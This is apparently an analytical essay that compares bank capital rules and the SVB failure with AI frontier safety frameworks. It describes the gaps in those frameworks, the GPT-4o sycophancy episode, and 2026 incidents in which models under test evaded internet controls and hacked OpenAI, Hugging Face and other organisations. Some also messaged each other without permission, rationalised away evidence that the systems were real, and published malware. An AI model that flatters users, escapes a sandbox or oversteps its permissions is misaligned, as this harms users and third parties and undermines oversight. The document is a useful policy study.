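Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to over 5%. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied how American banks had prepared and how they reacted. Interest-rate swaps, the most common hedge, protected only about 6% of the banking system's assets, and over three-quarters of the banks that reported on swaps used none. Among 62 banks that published the duration of their assets, the average was 4.6 years, even after hedging. A rise of 2 percentage points would therefore cut the value of those assets by about 9%. The same percentage loss across the whole banking system would be roughly $2 trillion.

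During 2021 and 2022, banks relabelled nearly $1 trillion of bonds from available for sale to held to maturity, more than half of it in the first six months of 2022. Granja and colleagues estimate that this kept about $175 billion of losses off the banks' balance sheets by the end of 2022. At more than a tenth of the banks that relabelled bonds, these losses exceeded half of their core capital.

Fragile banks were the most likely to relabel bonds as held-to-maturity, though they were the least able to promise to hold them that long. Deposits above the insurance limit are the ones that customers withdraw first when they get nervous. More than 10% of banks that relied on such deposits for over half their funding relabelled bonds, compared with only 1% of banks that relied on them for less than 20%.

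The capital rule can explain only part of this. JPMorgan Chase, which had lost the filter, moved $104.5 billion in 2021, nearly half of that year's total. But most banks still had the filter, so relabelling did nothing for their regulatory capital. Granja and colleagues suggest other motives for them. The Federal Home Loan Banks, an important source of loans to banks, looked at a measure of capital that included losses on available-for-sale bonds. Supervisors also treated losses under the two labels differently when deciding whether a bank needed corrective action. Banks supervised only by national authorities relabelled less than those that also answered to a state regulator, and earlier research found state regulators more lenient.

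Fuster and colleagues examined the same period with bond-by-bond records from the 30 to 35 largest banks. These banks became more careful about new purchases. Each quarter in 2021, they bought bonds worth around 20% of their portfolios. Over most of 2022–23, they bought 3–4% a quarter and chose bonds with shorter durations. But they sold fewer bonds than usual and did not hedge more.

Banks sold so little partly because of the filter. In the last table, the bank with the filter and available-for-sale bonds reports $20 million of capital while it keeps the bonds. If it sells them, the loss enters its earnings and its capital drops to $4 million. Fuster and colleagues found that, compared with a bond trading below its recorded cost, banks were three to four times more likely to sell one trading at about that cost and eight to nine times more likely to sell one trading above it. Banks with the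 filter were about twice as reluctant to sell at a loss, and the duration of their portfolios also increased more.

This is the best evidence that the treatment of unrealized losses affected the risk itself, not just how it was labeled. All four signs of steering are present, though the timing is less clear-cut because the filter was decades old and the change was that banks now had large losses to realize. The evidence shows that the filter gave banks a reason to keep the bonds once they had lost value, as regulators had feared in 2012, but not that it made banks buy them.

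The two papers disagree about why banks stayed so exposed. Granja and colleagues suspect that some of the weaker banks were gambling on a fall in rates, with the deposit insurer bearing much of the loss if they were wrong. Over a quarter of the listed banks that reported hedges reduced them in 2022, and banks with fragile funding reduced them most. Fuster and colleagues think the large banks were mostly stuck with their exposure. These banks switched to shorter bonds, which a bank seeking more interest-rate risk would be unlikely to do, and the banks with the most to gain from a gamble did not hold more of the bonds that became riskiest.

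Those were mainly mortgage-backed bonds, whose duration changes with interest rates. When rates go up, homeowners stop refinancing their low-rate mortgages, so investors wait longer for their money. At the large banks, the duration of bonds that borrowers could repay early rose from about 4 years to 6 during 2022. At the 62 banks in the other study, the duration of total assets rose from 4.6 years to 5.1. Granja and colleagues treat this as a further sign that banks had cut their hedges, but it could have happened without any decision by the banks.

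They also disagree about accounting. Banks can't get favourable accounting treatment for hedges on held-to-maturity bonds, and it is difficult to get for hedges on mortgage-backed ones. Fuster and colleagues consider this a serious constraint, while Granja and colleagues estimate that it probably mattered little for most banks. Some of the disagreement may come from the samples, as the gambling account rests largely on smaller and more fragile banks, so both could be right about the banks they describe.

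### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Deposits grew rapidly during 2020 and 2021, and the bank put a large part of the money into long-dated bonds, mostly mortgage-backed. By then it had over $200 billion in assets, but a bank of that size could still choose to keep unrealized losses out of its capital. SVB had chosen to do so, as had Signature Bank, which failed in the same week. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that banks of this kind had that option even before Congress loosened other rules for mid-sized banks in 2018.

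SVB must have known about the risk. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure found that it had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, the bank dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits. This lowered the reported risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. In the deposit example, the change would be like moving from the first row of the table toward the last.

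SVB also removed its hedges, which covered about 12% of its bonds at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later. Granja and colleagues connect this with a rise in duration from 3.7 to 5.6 years. The hedges probably explain only a minor part of that rise, because the hedged 12% would have needed a duration of about 16 years to account for all 1.9 years of it. More of the increase probably came from homeowners who stopped refinancing.

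By the end of March 2022, SVB had already lost about $7 billion on its bonds, against $16 billion of equity, according to a Fortune article that Fuster and colleagues quote. Selling the bonds would have made those losses count against its regulatory capital, which was unaffected as long as it sold nothing.

Supervisors saw much of this. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that they issued several findings against Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in its last four years but missed some of the problems that led to its failure. In August 2022, the team responsible for banks of SVB's size put interest-rate risk on a "watch list" for the following year. The Federal Reserve found that one set of review materials discussed unrealized losses, but only for a group of larger banks that did not include SVB.

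Supervisors were slow to respond formally. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco issued a supervisory letter in August 2022 that set out SVB's deficiencies and said it would take informal, non-public action. Seven months later, officials were still finalizing the agreement with the bank and a lower rating for its handling of interest-rate risk. The review attributed the delay partly to a supervisory culture that emphasized reducing the burden on banks and in which supervisors were expected to gather more proof before they acted.

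On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank two days later.

So SVB never needed extra capital for its interest-rate risk. The fixed formula had no charge for it, the filter and the held-to-maturity label kept the losses out of its capital, and the supervisors who could have demanded more had not finished their paperwork. Banks publish these losses every quarter, but rating agencies had not downgraded SVB (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

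SVB's case looks more like steering than neglect, because the bank's managers knew about the interest-rate risk and changed how they measured it. But the strongest evidence is about what they did in 2022, after the bonds had lost value. A bank that receives a large inflow of deposits has to put the money somewhere, and one bank's case can't show whether a capital charge on interest-rate risk would have made SVB choose shorter-term bonds in 2021.

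### The 2026 proposal

On 19 March 2026, American regulators proposed to count unrealized losses when measuring the capital of more banks. The change is part of a package, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), that would slightly reduce the total capital banks need. The law firm Covington explains in *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026) that the filter would end, with a transition period, for banks in regulatory Categories III and IV. These are mostly banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets, so a bank of SVB's size would be covered.

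Walker (2026), in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*, reported that unrealized losses at American regional banks grew by $18 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI) reached 15% of their core capital.

Regulators took comments until 18 June. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on final capital rules for larger banks before the end of the year, according to Reuters (Schroeder, 2026).

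If the filter ends for these banks, they should be more willing to sell bonds that have lost value, because waiting would no longer protect their capital. But according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), the proposal applies to bonds labelled available for sale. Bonds labelled held to maturity would still count at about what the bank paid. When larger banks faced the same choice in 2014, they labelled more of their longest-dated bonds held to maturity.

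## Which risks AI evaluation regimes list and which they leave out

The gap in the Basel rulebook was easy to find because the rules state which risks need capital under the formula and which are left to supervisors. AI developers instead work under several lists of risks, some of which they wrote themselves. A risk can appear on one list but not another, or be listed without a threshold.

### The current lists

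OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish a frontier safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Document | Risks listed | What triggers a duty | What follows |
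|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risks include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | A model's abilities, or the way people use it, reach a described threshold | Anthropic's own planned protections, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry |
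| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | A model reaches a "tracked" or "critical" capability level | Safeguards, then a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A model reaches a new risk tier | No release until safeguards bring the risk to an acceptable level |

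All four documents cover biological and chemical weapons, and all four cover AI that speeds up AI research. But two companies can list the same risk and set the threshold at very different heights. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is for AI to cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the equivalent bar at double the normal speed. Its example is a year in which better algorithms and more computing power together make training nine times as effective. Double speed would mean two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. A company whose progress tripled because of AI would be over Anthropic's bar and well short of OpenAI's. (Both companies have a second route to the threshold. For OpenAI it is an AI agent better than any human research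 scientist, and for Anthropic it is a model that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost.)

The documents also differ on how bad a harm must be to count. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no number and refers to existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. An attack that might kill 500 people meets the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework but not in the Preparedness Framework. Neither threshold suits harm spread across many separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in a year, in 60 different households, no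 single incident would come near 50 deaths.

### What a result costs the developer

Even within one framework, the same rating can require more safeguards in one category than in another, much as banks must hold more capital against company loans than against mortgages. At OpenAI's High level, a model with biological or chemical abilities needs tighter security and protection against malicious users before release. A model with cyber abilities needs both, and before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. For self-improvement, the framework's table asks only for tighter security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI has a reason for the difference, since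 a model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems that monitor it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the listed thresholds, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. That reasoning can only cover the harms on the list. Google has separate responsibility policies for the rest. In April 2026, it added a lower set of thresholds to catch significant risks earlier, but so far these apply only to weapons and to AI research and misalignment.

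Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Suppose a model could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal or misuse such a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because, it argues, a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping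 commitments the company would not follow in practice.

OpenAI and Google also let competitors' actions affect their safety decisions, whereas a bank's risk weights don't fall because a rival has lent recklessly. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise much, and remain more protective than the other company. Google may consider what other public models can already do when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

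The lists change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page shows four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was still under way on 18 August, after the warning about Astra. OpenAI rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework when it released the model in September.

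### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI also publishes the rule by which it chooses its categories. It drew partly on a similar framework from Meta. Under the April 2025 version, a capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and duties, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
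- **Severe:** the harm would reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

Most criteria for listing a risk describe the danger itself, but measurability depends on what testers can do. Requiring it excludes hard-to-measure risks by design. If two capabilities are equally likely to kill thousands of people but only one has a good test, only that one can have a threshold that holds up a launch. The other can't have such a threshold until somebody invents a test for it.

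A decent argument for listing only measurable risks is that a threshold needs something to measure. If a company promised to hold back any model that was "too manipulative" but had no way to test for it, its managers could interpret the promise however they wanted on launch day. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas where the company already has mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards.

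OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the five criteria and are not ready for thresholds, but could cause severe harm or weaken the safeguards against it. The list includes long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction), sandbagging (performing worse in a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI commits to studying how these capabilities might cause harm, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. Some of them also matter for models that score highly elsewhere. For example, if a model has High cyber abilities and OpenAI finds that it can deceive its overseers, the company may have to take that into account when it makes the case for its safeguards.

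Under these criteria, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list in April 2025, an odd result given how severe a nuclear attack would be. OpenAI gave two reasons. An attack is less likely because it would require scarce material and a great deal of money, and the risk is hard for a company to measure fully by itself because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about such weapons and tests whether they do.

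The plausibility criterion also excludes risks that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a process for seeking out unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to losing this process because it treated unknown dangers as a threat before anyone had identified them. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped its Low and Medium ratings. OpenAI said the two levels had played no operational part, but Mowshowitz thought they helped people place models on a scale. A model just short of High now has no rating, although OpenAI still promises to publish its test results for major releases.

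Slow harms are hard to fit under the last criterion. If AI-written propaganda wore down trust in elections over ten years, people would not feel the damage at once, and it would be hard to show in advance that nobody could repair it.

### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of the tracked categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and did not make it a research category.

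Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, writing that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. It did not specify which of the five criteria they failed. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. It also said it would keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

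Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to AI persuasion but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook", and he quoted the old Critical level in reply. His objection is strong for a model at that level and weaker for the persuasion people met in 2025. A chatbot that writes slightly better political advertisements adds to an existing harm, and voters can argue back. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely cause a severe and new harm. That harm might not be easy to remedy either, since the people organising the remedy would also be open to persuasion. The Preparedness Framework exists to prepare for models that nobody has built yet, so the extreme case should have decided the matter.

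That leaves measurability, on which Google DeepMind (2026) has since provided some evidence by describing a method for testing manipulation on human volunteers. The researchers first record each person's attitude to a subject. They then randomly assign people to use no AI, talk to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or talk to a model told to steer them. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, check whether people's behaviour has changed too, and explain the experiment to them. The method measures both how well the model changes minds (its efficacy) and how readily it tries to manipulate people (its propensity).

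Researchers can at least partly test for manipulation before a release. Google lists harmful manipulation among its critical capability levels, although it calls that level exploratory. But a conversation with a volunteer who knows it is part of a study is very different from an election campaign run through thousands of fake accounts. The experiment weakens the claim that nobody can measure persuasion, but it doesn't show that the result would track the potential for severe harm as closely as OpenAI's second criterion requires.

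### What legal duties added to OpenAI's list

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, naming it one of four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

The other three risks each have a table describing what a model can do at each tier. Manipulation has only a short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three, but is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand. That makes some sense for influence operations, because each message may look harmless until someone notices hundreds of accounts posting the same thing. But this monitoring begins after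 launch, so it cannot give the company a reason to delay the launch.

The tiers for the other risks mostly repeat thresholds OpenAI already had. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For loss of control, OpenAI describes its tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The settled tiers therefore cover only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, the three categories OpenAI had chosen for itself in 2025. Writing for regulators led the company to list more risks, but not to set a firm threshold for any of the new ones.

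### Gaps inside a listed category

Counting a company's risk categories overstates how much it tests, because a category's name is often broader than its tests. OpenAI's first tracked category covers biological and chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, explaining that biological weapons could do more damage. Its tests follow five stages, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. A model that does poorly at these tasks could in principle still be good at chemistry.

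The Frontier Governance Framework has a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its upper tiers describe only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI says it will keep researching nuclear and radiological threats and consulting national security experts.

Anthropic narrows one of its categories in the same way. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. One reason is that AI research probably suits the present strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. This is OpenAI's measurability criterion applied within a category. Another reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, which would justify starting with it even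 if every field were equally easy to test.

OpenAI's three tracked categories also leave out what a model tends to do, because all three depend on what it can do. A new model that is no better at hacking or biology than the last one, but much more inclined to deceive its users, would cross no tracked threshold. OpenAI's framework deals with such tendencies mainly in its research categories. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is broader, since it depends partly on how much people rely on an AI system and what they let it access. An evaluator therefore needs to look beyond the model itself to determine whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic also plans to report on both its models' tendencies and their abilities.

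In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that its approach had to extend beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Some of its new monitoring covers all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which a model at or above a set level of general capability uses tools, regardless of risk category.

### Company lists and binding law

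A more general objection is that company evaluations draw attention away from binding law. If developers can show lawmakers a working set of tests and policies, lawmakers may see less need for rules of their own. They may also think of AI risk in terms of the categories companies have chosen, and overlook harms that no company tests for.

The best defense of voluntary frameworks is that laws followed them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar ones by the time it analyzed Anthropic's policy. GovAI credits these frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic itself argues that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough, possibly through national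 regulation.

GovAI's history is stronger evidence against the charge that evaluations prevent regulation than against the worry about categories, since a law built on company frameworks could easily inherit their gaps. OpenAI's two documents give mixed evidence on this. The one it wrote for regulators has a much lower bar for severe harm and includes manipulation, so it is more than a copy of the company's earlier choices. But OpenAI still decides for itself what counts as a tier, and it has not yet defined one for manipulation.

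## Two AI harms that appeared where no test was looking

At least two kinds of serious harm since 2025 have come from risks that AI developers were not testing for at the time. ChatGPT flattered its users, and some of them grew dependent on it or lost touch with reality. In 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into the computer systems of other organisations. The frontier safety frameworks gave developers little reason to look for either problem. This may have steered developers away from these risks, but they might also have overlooked them without the frameworks.

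### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear even when that was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

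The problem started in training, which OpenAI does partly by scoring its chatbots' answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added scores from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new scores, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

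The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for deception and false statements too, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

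*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the same decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that people in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, a measure the product team cared about a great deal. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it returned to a version from March that was also too sycophantic in the view of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

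### How emotional reliance became a standard test

In late April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces. By the autumn, the number was 800 million. At that scale, a fault that affects a tiny share of users can harm many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times write that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

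These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That study also can't show how much of the difference chatbot use caused, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. But OpenAI still had no launch test for emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. By October it had written one, and it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that standard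 safety testing for future models would include emotional reliance. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 before and after this work. A higher score means fewer of the model's test answers broke OpenAI's rules.

| Test | Available at the August launch? | 15 August version | 3 October version |
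|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | No | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | No | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Suicidal intent | Yes | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Harassment and threats | Yes | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | Yes | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The two risks that initially had no test had the lowest scores in August and improved most once OpenAI could measure them. We would expect this if developers work hardest on what they test, but the effect is probably smaller than it looks in the table. OpenAI builds these tests from conversations that its current models handle badly, so the first scores on a new test are bound to be low.

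The older tests provide weak evidence on whether different kinds of safety work compete for effort. If such work does compete, work on emotional reliance should have lowered other scores. Ten of the eleven older scores in the comparison rose, and the score for extremism fell by less than a hundredth. (On a separate test of factual questions, the share of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.) So OpenAI seems to have added two safety tests without doing worse on the others. The comparison can't rule out that it did less about some risk that still had no test, which is where a reduction in effort would be most likely.

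OpenAI has also begun to test for danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI reports that giving GPT-5.5 Instant more context from earlier conversations improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. By October 2026, the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits, accusing ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to harm themselves or others.

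The eight states rely on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people into believing ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

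No court has ruled on these claims, but the suits already make harm to users more expensive for OpenAI. In the model of a developer dividing its safety effort, this raises *q*, the gain from unmeasured work, which weakens the pull toward a risk that no framework lists. The suits may have sped up the October tests, although OpenAI had promised in May 2025, before the first suit, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

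### Demand for an agreeable chatbot

The sycophancy case shows two of the four signs of steering. Doubts about flattery did not hold up the launch, although a bad result on cybersecurity or biological weapons could hold one up. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. The harm also shows up outside the framework's scores, in the newspaper's cases and in OpenAI's later tests.

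However, OpenAI did more about users' emotional welfare after adopting the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so the timing does not fit the idea that the framework drew effort away from it. OpenAI began its first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, and was already researching emotional reliance when the sycophantic update came out. It removed persuasion from the framework in the same month as the update, but it had no launch test for sycophancy while persuasion was still listed.

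Comparing companies doesn't support the claim that evaluation categories steer developers either. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, the year before any developer published a frontier safety framework. OpenAI was therefore already behind on this risk before either company had a list of categories that could have steered it. But two companies are a poor sample, and they differ in many other ways.

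Commercial demand explains the launch better. People liked this version and came back to it, so OpenAI would have wanted to release it under any safety framework or none. The demand continued after the company knew about the harm. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used the old model every day.

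Neglect explains the missing test only if it includes failing to act on warnings. In 2020, OpenAI's policy researcher Gretchen Krueger found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some harm to users, she told the reporters, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." People at the company saw the danger, but no launch test measured it. A test that could block a launch might well have stopped the April update. The lack of one made the release easier, which is a much weaker claim than that OpenAI made its chatbot flattering because nobody measured flattery.

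### Rules that begin at release

When a company uses a model only internally, no outside users can complain about it in public, as they can about a chatbot. Most safety duties are also weaker for internal use. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found a similar pattern in law. They trace it to how governments regulate ordinary products, where the danger starts when a company sells them. But an AI model can do consequential work long before anyone sells it. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, give it access to private code, and let it launch training runs for other models. The model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than in the restricted form customers get.

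Kwon and Casper compared three sets of rules and one proposal as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Do they cover use inside the company? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Partly; they exempt research, but the line between research and everyday use is unclear | Detailed assessments of abilities only for models released outside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly summaries, without the test data behind them |
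| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Regulators can enforce it only after release | Code and models on request, if regulators know which company to ask |

Even a law that clearly covers internal use is hard to apply. Companies release products in numbered versions, which gives an assessor something fixed to examine, but they can change an internal system every day. An internal system also has no customers, reviewers or journalists to tell regulators that it exists.

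Most of these duties apply even less to training and testing. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as the use of a working system within the company, which excludes systems still in development. The EU's exemption expressly covers testing before a product goes on the market.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models were supposed to have no open access to the internet. They got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden how capable the models were.

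OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it covered many large training runs and most internal coding work, not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One team had also noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp how serious this was.

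OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tests like these, which takes substantial computing power. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. OpenAI also wrote a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, so the company already had effective protection that it wasn't using in its own tests.

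OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly left a connection open.

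Anthropic at first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) retracted that description in September. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In reruns, it continued its attack even when researchers strengthened the signs that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

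Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It now runs such exercises, and in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts their real-world behaviour.

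The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes the same problem at Meta, which disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, again after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access.

### What explains the break-ins

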